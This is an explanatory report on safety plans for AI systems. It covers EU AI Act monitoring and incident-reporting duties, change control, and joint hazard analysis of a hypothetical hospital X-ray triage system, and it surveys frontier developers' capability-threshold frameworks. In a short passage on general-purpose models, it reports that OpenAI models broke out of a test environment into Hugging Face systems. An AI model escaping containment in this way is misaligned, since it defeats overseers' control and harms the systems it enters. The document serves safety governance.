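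Recalls give a rough idea of how soon faults come to light. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. An early recall can be a sign of active monitoring, and a device with no recall may be safe or may have faults that nobody has noticed. These early recalls are still a reason to monitor most closely in the first months.

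A warning does not always lead to action. Many organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model four years after the University of Michigan published results showing that it performed poorly.

The offshore industry has long learned from its accidents, but it has even less information about AI incidents. By 2025, Havtil had received no reports of such incidents and had seen no systematic reporting inside the companies, and nobody had investigated one.

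### Article 72: the post-market monitoring plan

EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The monitoring system must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the product's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the AI system still meets the high-risk requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its AI system interacts with others. The monitoring plan forms part of the technical documentation.

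Deployers hold much of the data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, which gives the X-ray provider no clear right to the hospital's diagnoses. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. A provider that wants a monthly count of confirmed collapsed lungs should therefore make it a requirement in the contract, which should also specify the format, the deadline and how patients' data will be protected.

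The medical device regulation already requires the X-ray provider to have a monitoring system. Article 72(4) of the AI Act lets the provider add the AI elements to that system instead of setting up a second one, if the result protects people equally well. Lenders and insurers with existing duties under financial services law have a similar option.

The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026, a deadline that still appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. The European Union's 2026 amendment replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Legislators argued that providers could then fit monitoring to their own organisation, but regulators will find it harder to compare different providers' plans. The guidance is also due late, leaving providers of hiring systems only three months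 before their duties start.

### Article 73: serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
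- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for AI that advises people. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* gives the example of a system whose wrong medical analysis leads a doctor to make a harmful decision. The harm still counts as an indirect result of the system's error, even though the doctor made the decision.

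The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A provider that retrains its model every month could destroy evidence for that analysis, so it needs to keep every version.

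For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because the device regulation has its own reporting system. If a patient dies after the X-ray system misses a collapsed lung, the provider reports the death as a device incident. It would use the AI Act's channel if the system unlawfully put patients of one ethnic group at a disadvantage. The device regulation also covers near misses that might have led to serious harm, whereas the AI Act's definition requires that harm occurred. Hiring software is not covered by device law, so the requirement to log its near misses comes from the provider's own plan.

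The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how the duty to report one fits with other reporting laws. The Commission had not published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

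General-purpose models have separate reporting rules. During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover the next one.

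### When the two duties begin

The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. A cautious provider might conclude that it already needs a monitoring plan.

In practice these duties do not yet apply to any system, because both articles concern high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. The amended Article 111(2) confirms this reading, since it applies the whole regulation to a system released before the postponed date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The law firm Pinsent Masons also lists monitoring and incident reporting among the high-risk rules in its account of the delay.

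| | Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 72 and 73 take practical effect | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Guidance and template for the monitoring plan | Due 2 September 2027 | Due 2 September 2027 |
| Guidance on serious incidents | Draft of September 2025 | Draft of September 2025 |
| Duties until then | Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection | Monitoring and incident reports under the medical device regulation |

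Under Article 111(2), older models lose their exemption if their design changes significantly. This gives a provider that knows its model misses certain cases a reason to delay the redesign that would fix the problem. The hospital can counter this by asking for a contract that sets a deadline for corrections.

### Change impact analysis

Monitoring will eventually show that something has to change, and the change can introduce new hazards. Before making it, the team carries out a change impact analysis, in which they describe the change, trace what it could affect, decide which tests to repeat and name the person who will approve the release.

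Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, divides changes to an AI system into four layers, which serve well as a checklist:

| Layer | Example for the X-ray queue |
|---|---|
| The model | The provider retrains it on images from a new scanner |
| The surrounding system | The hospital's software starts sending images in a different format |
| The safeguards | The hospital raises the waiting limit |
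| The organisation | The hospital moves the monthly count from the safety lead to the provider |

Only the first of these touches the model, and a team that analysed only model updates would overlook the other three.

The analysis must also cover whoever uses the system's output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and a second, from another company, uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first provider retrains its system on a larger population, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores produced differently from those it was tested with, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither provider can see the whole chain, so the hospital has to keep a list of which systems feed which others.

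### Retesting, versions and the way back

Retesting should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old X-ray model misses 30 of 600 archived collapsed lungs and the new one misses 24. The new version misses fewer overall, but its 24 misses may include 15 patients whose collapsed lungs the old version detected. If most of those 15 use wheelchairs, the provider has moved risk onto wheelchair users. A period of silent running, in which the new version processes live images without affecting the queue, adds evidence that testing on archived images cannot provide.

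Versioning means giving every release a number and recording what went into it. For AI this includes the trained model, its training data, the software that prepares the images, and the settings, which are easy to forget. In one of Schnurr's cases, a personnel department lowers the cut-off for its shortlist in the vendor's configuration screen. This changes the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. The system should also record the version number with every result, because otherwise nobody can tell which model missed a given patient.

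If a release goes wrong, the team can return to an earlier version. This is a good safeguard when the rest of the system has not changed. But if the new version was built for a new scanner, the old one may never have been trained or tested on that scanner's images, and going back could replace one fault with another.

A team should rehearse the return to an earlier version before it needs it, because reverting can make a fault worse. In August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, which still ran the old software, the update activated a disused function that sent out a flood of unintended orders. To stop the orders, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which caused the same fault there. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

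### Approving changes in advance

Regulators used to approve a fixed product and review it again when it changed. This works badly for a model that its provider wants to retrain often. Requiring a new approval for every update keeps known faults in use for longer, but if no update needs approval, the product in use soon differs from the one that was approved.

The US answer for medical devices is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make the planned changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts:

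- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out the method: how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and the combined effect of all of them.

A version that fails its criteria stays out of use. The changes should also keep the device within its intended use. A plan for the X-ray queue could therefore cover retraining for new scanners, but a version that dismissed images without a radiologist's review would need a new submission.

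The EU instead defines which changes require a new assessment. These substantial modifications are changes after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. A system modified in this way counts as new. If someone other than the provider makes the change, that party becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. A hospital that retrained the X-ray model on its own images could become its provider in this way.

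Schnurr explains that the idea comes from general EU product law. Under the Commission's guide to that law, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This exemption helps less with a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any image.

Both systems favour providers that plan changes in advance, which raises the question of how broadly a provider may define those changes. Schnurr points out that EU providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition lets corrections reach patients quickly, but approving a plan that covers "improvements to the model" in general means approving changes that nobody has examined. The American system guards against this better, because the FDA reviews the list of changes, whereas most EU providers under Annex III assess themselves. Schnurr proposes that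 EU guidance give criteria and examples to show which changes the initial assessment can and cannot cover, as existing guidance for medical software does. The AI Office was working on guidelines in June 2026. Until they appear, a provider is safest if it names each planned change and states the limits within which performance must stay.

### A model that its provider retrains every month

Suppose the X-ray provider wants to retrain its model monthly on recent images. In the United States, a change control plan could cover this if it specified the type of data, the tests and the pass mark. In the EU, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance for systems that "continue to learn" after release. It is unclear whether a model that learns in monthly batches fits those words, but the definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes, so the result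 should be the same either way. The exemption does not cover changes that take performance outside the range the provider assessed.

Schnurr's example shows how routine retraining can become a substantial modification without anyone noticing. A personnel department retrains its model on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment set a limit for such shifts.

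The legal requirements are manageable, but the evidence is harder to obtain. The hospital sees 50 collapsed lungs a month, which is barely enough for the smallest useful test and would leave almost none for training. A test that a model with 95% sensitivity would usually pass needs more than 2,000 cases, about as many as over forty hospitals of this size see in a month. Frequent attempts also give inadequate models more chances to pass by luck. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate version, the chance that at least one of twelve such versions passes in a year is 46%.

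Repeated retraining creates two further risks. If each monthly version performs half a percentage point worse than the last, each will look acceptable, but performance will fall from 95% to 89% in a year. The provider should therefore compare each version with the one originally approved. The training labels can also become less accurate. If radiologists begin to overlook abnormalities that the system does not flag, they will report those images as normal, and the next version will be trained on those errors.

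Monthly retraining makes little sense for this hospital. The provider could retrain once or twice a year on pooled images, and use the months between to find out how the current version performs.

### A supplier that changes the underlying model without notice

Suppose the X-ray provider has built its system on an image model that another company hosts, and that company replaces the model overnight. The product's name, version number and screen stay the same, but its answers now come from a different model.

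A US change control plan would not cover this change, because the plan authorises changes that the manufacturer makes under its own protocol, and nobody followed the protocol here. The manufacturer would have to work out afterwards whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the change generally needs a new submission.

The EU position is less clear. Schnurr discusses a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in a hiring system with a newer one, significantly affecting the system's accuracy, and concludes that the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates. A provider's claim that it foresaw them in general terms is weak if the supplier gave no notice, because the provider cannot keep a change within assessed limits without knowing that it has happened. The test also depends on whether the change affects compliance, which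 nobody can know until someone has tested the new model. The provider remains responsible for the system even if it did not know the model had changed.

Both legal tests therefore come too late to protect the first patients, so the provider has to rely on its contract and its own checks. The written agreement that Article 25(4) of the Act requires can oblige the supplier to keep a named version available, give notice (say, 90 days) before withdrawing it, and supply test results for its replacement.

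The provider can also detect a swap without waiting for misses to accumulate. Each night it runs the same 200 archived images through the model and compares the scores with those of the approved version. An image model with fixed settings should return practically identical scores, so a clear difference in even one score reveals a change by the next morning, while the monthly trigger could take weeks. Language models often vary their wording between runs, so a hiring system would need a larger set of test applications and a comparison of average scores. If the scores change, the provider treats the model as a new version and the hospital returns to its manual queue until the tests are done. If a supplier will neither keep the version fixed nor give notice of changes, the provider's only sound option is to run a copy of the model that it controls itself.

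## Joint teams of safety engineers, AI specialists and domain experts

If a supplier swaps the model behind the X-ray queue, an AI specialist can see from the nightly test scores that something has changed. A radiologist then has to judge which patients the new errors could hurt, and a safety engineer has to check whether the waiting limit would still protect them. Few people can do all of this, so whoever writes the safety plan has to bring several professions together and specify what each contributes.

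### What each group knows

Safety engineers know how accidents develop and what stops them. In the oil industry, they commonly use the bow-tie diagram, which Ringstad and colleagues describe from their work at Equinor. It has an unwanted event in the middle, the barriers that prevent it on the left, and the barriers that limit the harm on the right. For the X-ray queue, the event could be that an X-ray showing a collapsed lung stays unread for more than two hours. The waiting limit is a barrier on the left, and a nurse noticing that the patient is struggling to breathe is one on the right. A safety engineer would ask whether a single fault could remove two of these barriers.

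AI specialists know where the data came from, how a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, and how far to trust a test result. They also know what is missing from the data. Ringstad and colleagues point out that oil companies have plenty of data from normal operation but little from incidents, which makes a model worse at detecting unusual patterns.

Safety engineers and AI developers can interpret the same accuracy figure very differently. Lootz and colleagues at Havtil report that many offshore models reach 70%, 80% or 90% accuracy in tests. An AI developer may be pleased with 90%, but to a safety engineer it means one error in ten. If every error were dangerous, that rate would be slightly too high even for SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level.

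Domain experts know how people do the work in practice, which often differs from the written procedure. Suppose radiographers at the example hospital phone the radiologist whenever they notice a collapsed lung on the machine's own screen. No procedure requires the call, so the provider could not learn about it from any document. If radiographers stop phoning because they expect the system to flag the image, the hospital loses a safeguard.

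### A joint hazard analysis of the X-ray queue

Nancy Leveson's STPA method suits a mixed team because it starts from who controls what, which people from any profession can discuss. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), for example, applies it to medical imaging.

Suppose the provider and the hospital do the analysis together before the hospital switches the system on. The provider sends a safety engineer and an AI specialist, and the hospital sends a radiologist, a radiographer and a ward nurse. Their findings in this example are invented.

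The team begins by agreeing on the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is a patient dying or suffering lasting injury because treatment comes too late. The AI specialist proposes "the model misses a collapsed lung" as the hazard. The safety engineer objects that this is only one possible cause of delayed treatment, and they settle on "an X-ray showing a collapsed lung stays unread for more than two hours", which can happen even when the model is right. The team adds a similar hazard for patients with other urgent conditions.

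Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of what each person or system can act on and what information they get back. The AI system sets the order of the queue, the queue software runs the waiting clock, the radiologist reads the images and phones the ward, and the radiographer can switch the system off. The diagram has no arrow from the radiologist's reports back to the provider, so the contract has to ensure that the provider receives the monthly count.

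The team then looks for unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions that could lead to a hazard. For each action, STPA users ask whether harm could follow if it does not happen, happens when it should not, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or lasts too long. The team asks this about the flag that moves an image to the front and the alert sent when an image has waited 90 minutes. Finally, it traces the causes and adds a task to the plan for each cause.

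| Unsafe action | Cause | Who finds it | Who would probably have missed it | Task for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collapsed lung gets no flag | The model has learned to recognise chest drains and misses patients without one | AI specialist | Safety engineer and hospital staff, who see only the overall sensitivity | Measure sensitivity separately for patients without a drain |
| A healthy lung gets a flag | The false alarm pushes back an X-ray showing a misplaced feeding tube, which the model does not look for | Ward nurse | AI specialist, who sees a false alarm as a statistical error, and safety engineer, who does not know why wards order X-rays | Let ward staff mark an X-ray as urgent |
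| The flag comes too late | A portable machine stores its images until someone docks it | Radiographer | AI specialist and safety engineer, who assume that images arrive at once | Start the waiting clock when the radiographer takes the X-ray |
| The flag ends too soon | The flag clears when the radiologist opens the image, and a phone call interrupts the reading | Radiologist | AI specialist and safety engineer, who treat an opened image as read | Keep the flag until the radiologist files a report |
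| The 90-minute alert reaches nobody | It appears on the same screen as the flag, and the radiologist is in another room | Safety engineer | AI specialist and hospital staff, who count the flag and the alert as separate safeguards | Send the alert to a phone as well |

Chest drains are a known problem in testing AI systems that detect collapsed lungs. Doctors insert these tubes to let trapped air out, so many archived X-rays of collapsed lungs show patients already being treated. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that a model had an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a visible drain but only 0.77 for those without. Suppose 300 of the hospital's 600 cases have a drain, and the system misses three of these and 27 of the other 300. The overall sensitivity of 95% would hide the lower figure of 91% for patients without a drain, who most need a fast reading.

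The docking delay shows why the team should meet instead of having the safety engineer consult each group separately. The radiographer has known for years that the machine stores images, but had no reason to mention it until the safety engineer asked when the waiting clock starts. If someone docks the machine 70 minutes after an X-ray and the clock starts only then, the alert goes out 160 minutes after the X-ray, 40 minutes past the limit. If the clock starts at the X-ray, the alert goes out at 90 minutes. An image that stays in the machine for three hours would still break the limit, so radiographers also need a rule about when to dock. Failure mode and effects analysis could easily have missed the delay, because no component fails.

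### What Norway's offshore regulator has seen

Lootz and colleagues report little contact between AI developers and companies' health, safety and risk experts in Norway's offshore industry. Many developers have come from other industries and know little about major accidents. Some developers and managers they met did not know that companies must qualify new technology before using it, which means showing through tests that it meets the safety requirements. The regulator had found no requirement that these developer groups be competent in risk assessment, and no plans to familiarise them with offshore work.

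Users take part in some projects, but sometimes they join late or focus on normal operation instead of how the system would perform in an accident. Projects frequently leave out safety delegates, who represent workers on safety matters, even when the technology significantly changes the organisation.

Havtil also finds that companies often assess one AI system at a time. Developers tend to consider a single system and a single user, but a control room has several people and many technologies. Two AI tools might raise warnings in the same minute, even though the risk assessment for each assumed that the operator would be free to respond. The operator could then be unable to cope, even if each assessment was sound for its tool alone.

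Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew major hazards well and were keen to qualify their systems properly. Some developers think highly of language models that search company documents, while others strongly oppose using them in high-risk work because small changes in the output can distort safety-critical information.

Havtil's staff based these findings on audits, meetings and conferences since 2018 and on research the agency commissioned, not on a controlled study. They do not say how many projects had each weakness, and because Havtil chooses its audits by risk, it may see more weak projects than a random sample would include. However, Havtil is a regulator with no product to sell, and Ringstad and colleagues, who work for a company it supervises, also criticise assessing AI models in isolation. The findings are therefore good evidence that the gap exists, but weak evidence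 of how common it is or how much harm it causes.

Havtil's staff also found that talking about uncertainty was a particularly useful way to start discussing safety with people from disciplines new to the industry. For example, an AI specialist who has never heard of a safety barrier can still explain what isn't known about how a model behaves.

### Interviews with development teams

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), an early study of cooperation in AI development, drew on interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations. Problems arose mainly where people had to agree on requirements, obtain training data, and fit the model into the product. The participants included data scientists, software engineers and managers, so the study mostly concerns ordinary software work. It also predates the spread of coding agents. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering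 Teams* (2026) examines communication and collaboration at a semiconductor company.

In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, a smaller study that is closer to safety work, Babu, Pandey and Durisic (2026) interviewed ten engineers who work on the software that lets cars recognise their surroundings. They asked about data leakage, which occurs when information passes between training data and test data. Machine-learning engineers saw it as a problem of how to split the data, while design and verification engineers were concerned with whether the data were representative and covered enough driving scenarios.

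Both concerns are legitimate, but using the same term for both can leave one unchecked. A machine-learning engineer might report that the team has checked for leakage, meaning that no drive appears in both the training and test sets. A verification engineer could take this to mean that the test covers snow and darkness, so nobody checks whether it does. Babu and colleagues recommend shared definitions, traceable data and continuous communication between the roles.

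*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) covers a wider range of jobs. Its fourteen participants, all based in the EU, included data labellers, engineers and compliance officers. The interviewers gave them short scenarios about regulation and data quality and asked what they would do. A safety lead could use the same method to find out whether anyone on a joint team expects to act when, for example, images from a new scanner look paler than usual. The radiologist, the AI specialist and the safety engineer would each read the scenario and answer separately.

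*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) provides some evidence of how domain experts respond to a hazard analysis. The researchers presented the hazards they had identified to the organisations concerned. Participants confirmed that some could occur and qualified others by pointing to existing safeguards. The analysis also made participants think about risks they had not considered before.

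Interviews are good evidence that professions misunderstand one another, but they cannot show that joint teams build safer systems. Showing that would require an experiment in which joint and separate teams analyse the same system and an outside panel counts the valid hazards each team finds.

### How the plan assigns the work

A joint analysis achieves little if nobody has to act on it. According to Myklebust and colleagues, the usual roles in a railway safety plan are a project manager, a reliability and safety manager, testers, verifiers, validators, quality staff, auditors and assessors. The X-ray provider would have to add an AI specialist and a domain expert.

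Each task needs one named owner, even if several people do the work. The plan must also state what competence the owner needs and how the company will check it. For the X-ray project, the AI specialist might have to spend two shifts in the radiology department before the hazard analysis. The safety engineer might have to explain why detecting 47 out of 47 cases is enough to support a sensitivity of 93.75%, and what the test leaves uncertain.

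At certain points, work should stop until people from each side have signed. An illustrative set for the X-ray system could look like this:

| Before the team | AI specialist confirms | Safety engineer confirms | Radiologist confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects training data | The data can cover the intended patients and machines | The hazard analysis identifies the most dangerous cases | The intended patients and machines match those in the hospital |
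| Runs the final test | No patient appears in both training and test data | The plan states the pass mark and the number of misses allowed | The diagnoses attached to the images are correct |
| Releases the system | The version for release is the one the team tested | Every hazard in the log has a safeguard that works | Staff can follow the safety protocol on a night shift |
| Changes the system | The list of changes is complete | The hazard analysis still holds | The change fits the way staff work |

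The safety engineer, the AI specialist and the domain expert each sign a statement that falls within their own expertise. If all three only signed a general approval of the release, each could assume that the others had checked the hard parts.

Someone also needs the power to stop a release. In the X-ray plan, any of the three signatories can hold up the release by refusing to sign. Only the provider's chief executive can overrule a refusal, and must do so in writing with a copy to the independent assessor. The power to refuse means little if the safety engineer reports to the head of product or loses a bonus when the release is late. The hospital's clinical safety lead can keep the system switched off, whatever the provider decides.

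An independent assessor checks the team's work. Myklebust and colleagues note that industries require different degrees of independence, and they recommend involving the assessor early, for instance to agree on which documents the project needs.

### Four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has set out a similar division of responsibility for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which have many uses. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Measure 8.1, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

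The measure names four responsibilities. The last column below adds the closest match at the X-ray provider, to which the Code does not apply.

| Responsibility | Task | Who can hold it | At the X-ray provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body | Board of directors |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | Head of product |
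| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, monitor their work and conduct risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Safety manager |
| Assurance | Advise the board on whether the risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside support as appropriate | Independent assessor |

The people whose work creates the risk are responsible for it. This makes sense because a head of research can delay a training run, while a risk officer may only be able to object. As a check, the executive who oversees support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may produce the risk. A company that follows this allocation is presumed to comply, but it may choose another structure.

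Measure 8.2 covers the resources these people need, including staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team without enough computing power cannot test a large model properly. Measure 8.3 concerns culture, and one of its suggested indicators is that staff report in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

The four responsibilities resemble the "three lines of defence" model common in company risk management. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies that model to AI developers, with the research team as the first line, risk management as the second and internal audit as the third. Researchers report to the chief executive, while the other two lines report to the board or its committees. Measure 8.1 is less strict, because it requires assurance staff to report to the board or another independent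 body but does not require this of the chief risk officer, who could therefore report to a chief executive who wants to launch.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety frameworks and found a median of 0% both for having an executive risk officer and for having a central risk function. Anthropic scored highest on the risk officer, at 75%, because its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on training and deployment. These scores are a year old, and they measure only what companies wrote down, so a company could have had a risk officer without mentioning one in its framework.

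The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to interpret these measures. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for companies. It considers each measure's wording, legal context and purpose, and compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies two principles of EU law that can favour different arrangements. Proportionality means that a rule should not burden a company more than the rule's aim requires, which favours simple arrangements in small companies. *Effet utile* means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect, which counts against an arrangement so simple that nobody can challenge the head of research.

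### Responsibility, independence and cost

A joint team may blur responsibility, since people who share a task can each leave it to the others. Ringstad and colleagues warn that AI can also create confusion about who is expected to do what. Naming an owner for each task solves this problem, provided that the owner can make decisions without the whole team's agreement. Keeping the professions apart does not solve it, because Lootz and colleagues found unclear responsibilities even in projects where developers and safety experts had little contact. In some cases, nobody could tell whether the provider or the deployer would maintain the system.

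Joint teams make it harder to keep safety assessment independent. A safety engineer who works with developers every day may come to share their assumptions and their worry about deadlines. A complete outsider avoids this, but may not know enough about the model to find its faults. For example, an X-ray system can appear to detect collapsed lungs when it is partly recognising the chest drains used to treat them. An assessor unaware of this problem could approve the system on its overall sensitivity alone.

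Projects usually have both a safety engineer inside the team and an assessor outside it with a separate reporting line. The assessor may explain what a standard requires, which Myklebust and colleagues consider part of the job, but should not design the solution and then judge it. This arrangement works well in railways, where assessors have established standards to apply, but less well for the most advanced AI models. Outsiders have reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

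Cost is the most practical objection, especially for small firms. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, observe that developers of machine-learning products rarely use methods such as STPA, which take a lot of labour and depend on highly experienced experts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* partly answers this by saying that people can learn the method because it is systematic, and that companies can take courses or hire experts.

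For the X-ray analysis, three four-hour meetings of five people would take 60 hours of staff time, and the safety engineer might need another 40 to prepare and write up the results. A firm that cannot pay for 100 hours of analysis will struggle to pay for the testing, which requires dozens or hundreds of confirmed cases. The provider can reuse much of the work, such as the analysis of the chest drain problem, which concerns every customer, but each new hospital has to check how its own portable machines send images. Hospital staff may be the scarcest resource, because meetings take radiologists away from reading X-rays, so the provider should expect to pay for their time.

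The Code of Practice makes similar allowances for smaller companies. One board member can hold the oversight role, and the board can review risk management periodically instead of relying on an internal audit function. Smaller companies still need an executive for support and monitoring, but the provisions for them do not repeat the ban on that person also running research. A small firm that combines the two roles saves a salary but loses its main internal check, so it has a greater need for an outside assessor.

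AI tools could reduce the cost further. Hong and colleagues propose using language models to automate part of a modified STPA, with people checking the critical steps. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) reports that some vendors and consultants promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. It also cites a test in which four leading language models wrote hazard scenarios for HAZOP, a method common in the process industry, and only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Models improve quickly, so the share may well be higher now. But if the drafts get better, managers might cut the time engineers have to think about unusual cases, and a language model cannot take into account that this hospital's portable machines store their images unless somebody supplies that information. The X-ray team should therefore have each member write down their own hazards before anyone opens the AI's list.

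## Plans for general-purpose models

The X-ray team could ask a radiographer when the portable machines send their images. Nobody can answer such questions for a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. One customer may use it to draft contracts, another to write software and a third to advise nurses, and the developer may never hear about most of these uses. If a safety plan depends on where people use the system, it is hardest to write for a model with thousands of uses.

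Developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, have responded with safety frameworks that start from what a model can do instead of what it is for.

### The law for models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. A model becomes part of a high-risk system only when somebody builds it into one, so the model developer's duties do not depend on an intended purpose. Developers generally must document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year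 later.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice spells out the stricter duties. A company that signs it has to write a framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used the chapter to draft a sample framework, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In the sample, the company always covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers of model capability, including at least one that its current models haven't reached, and lists the safeguards each tier requires. It also estimates when its models may reach the next tier, which is the closest the document comes to the dates in a safety plan.

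California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* it is unclear what counts as a violation. These fines also give companies a reason to promise little. Anthropic and OpenAI now handle legal duties in separate documents. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to address SB 53 and the Code, while keeping an older framework for internal practices that go beyond the law.

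### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold requires a company to have certain safeguards if its model can do a certain thing. In METR's sample, a model crosses the cyberattack threshold when it succeeds half the time at security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must also check the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber functions and watch for misuse.

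A model could cross a threshold between two rounds of testing, so Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers its subsidiary Google DeepMind, sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before that one. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, added "tracked" levels for significant harm that falls short of severe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas it tracks, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that evidence and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, OpenAI's first. With the right tools and access, Astra could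 find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Stronger safeguards were required because of the rating.

OpenAI had described the condition more than a year before a model met it, which is how a threshold should work. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework in August, as its first model approached the strictest level. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed, so the company had a financial interest in what the new rules would require.

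Anthropic has changed its approach more openly. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research group GovAI. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delay highly capable models either when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the newest on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page.

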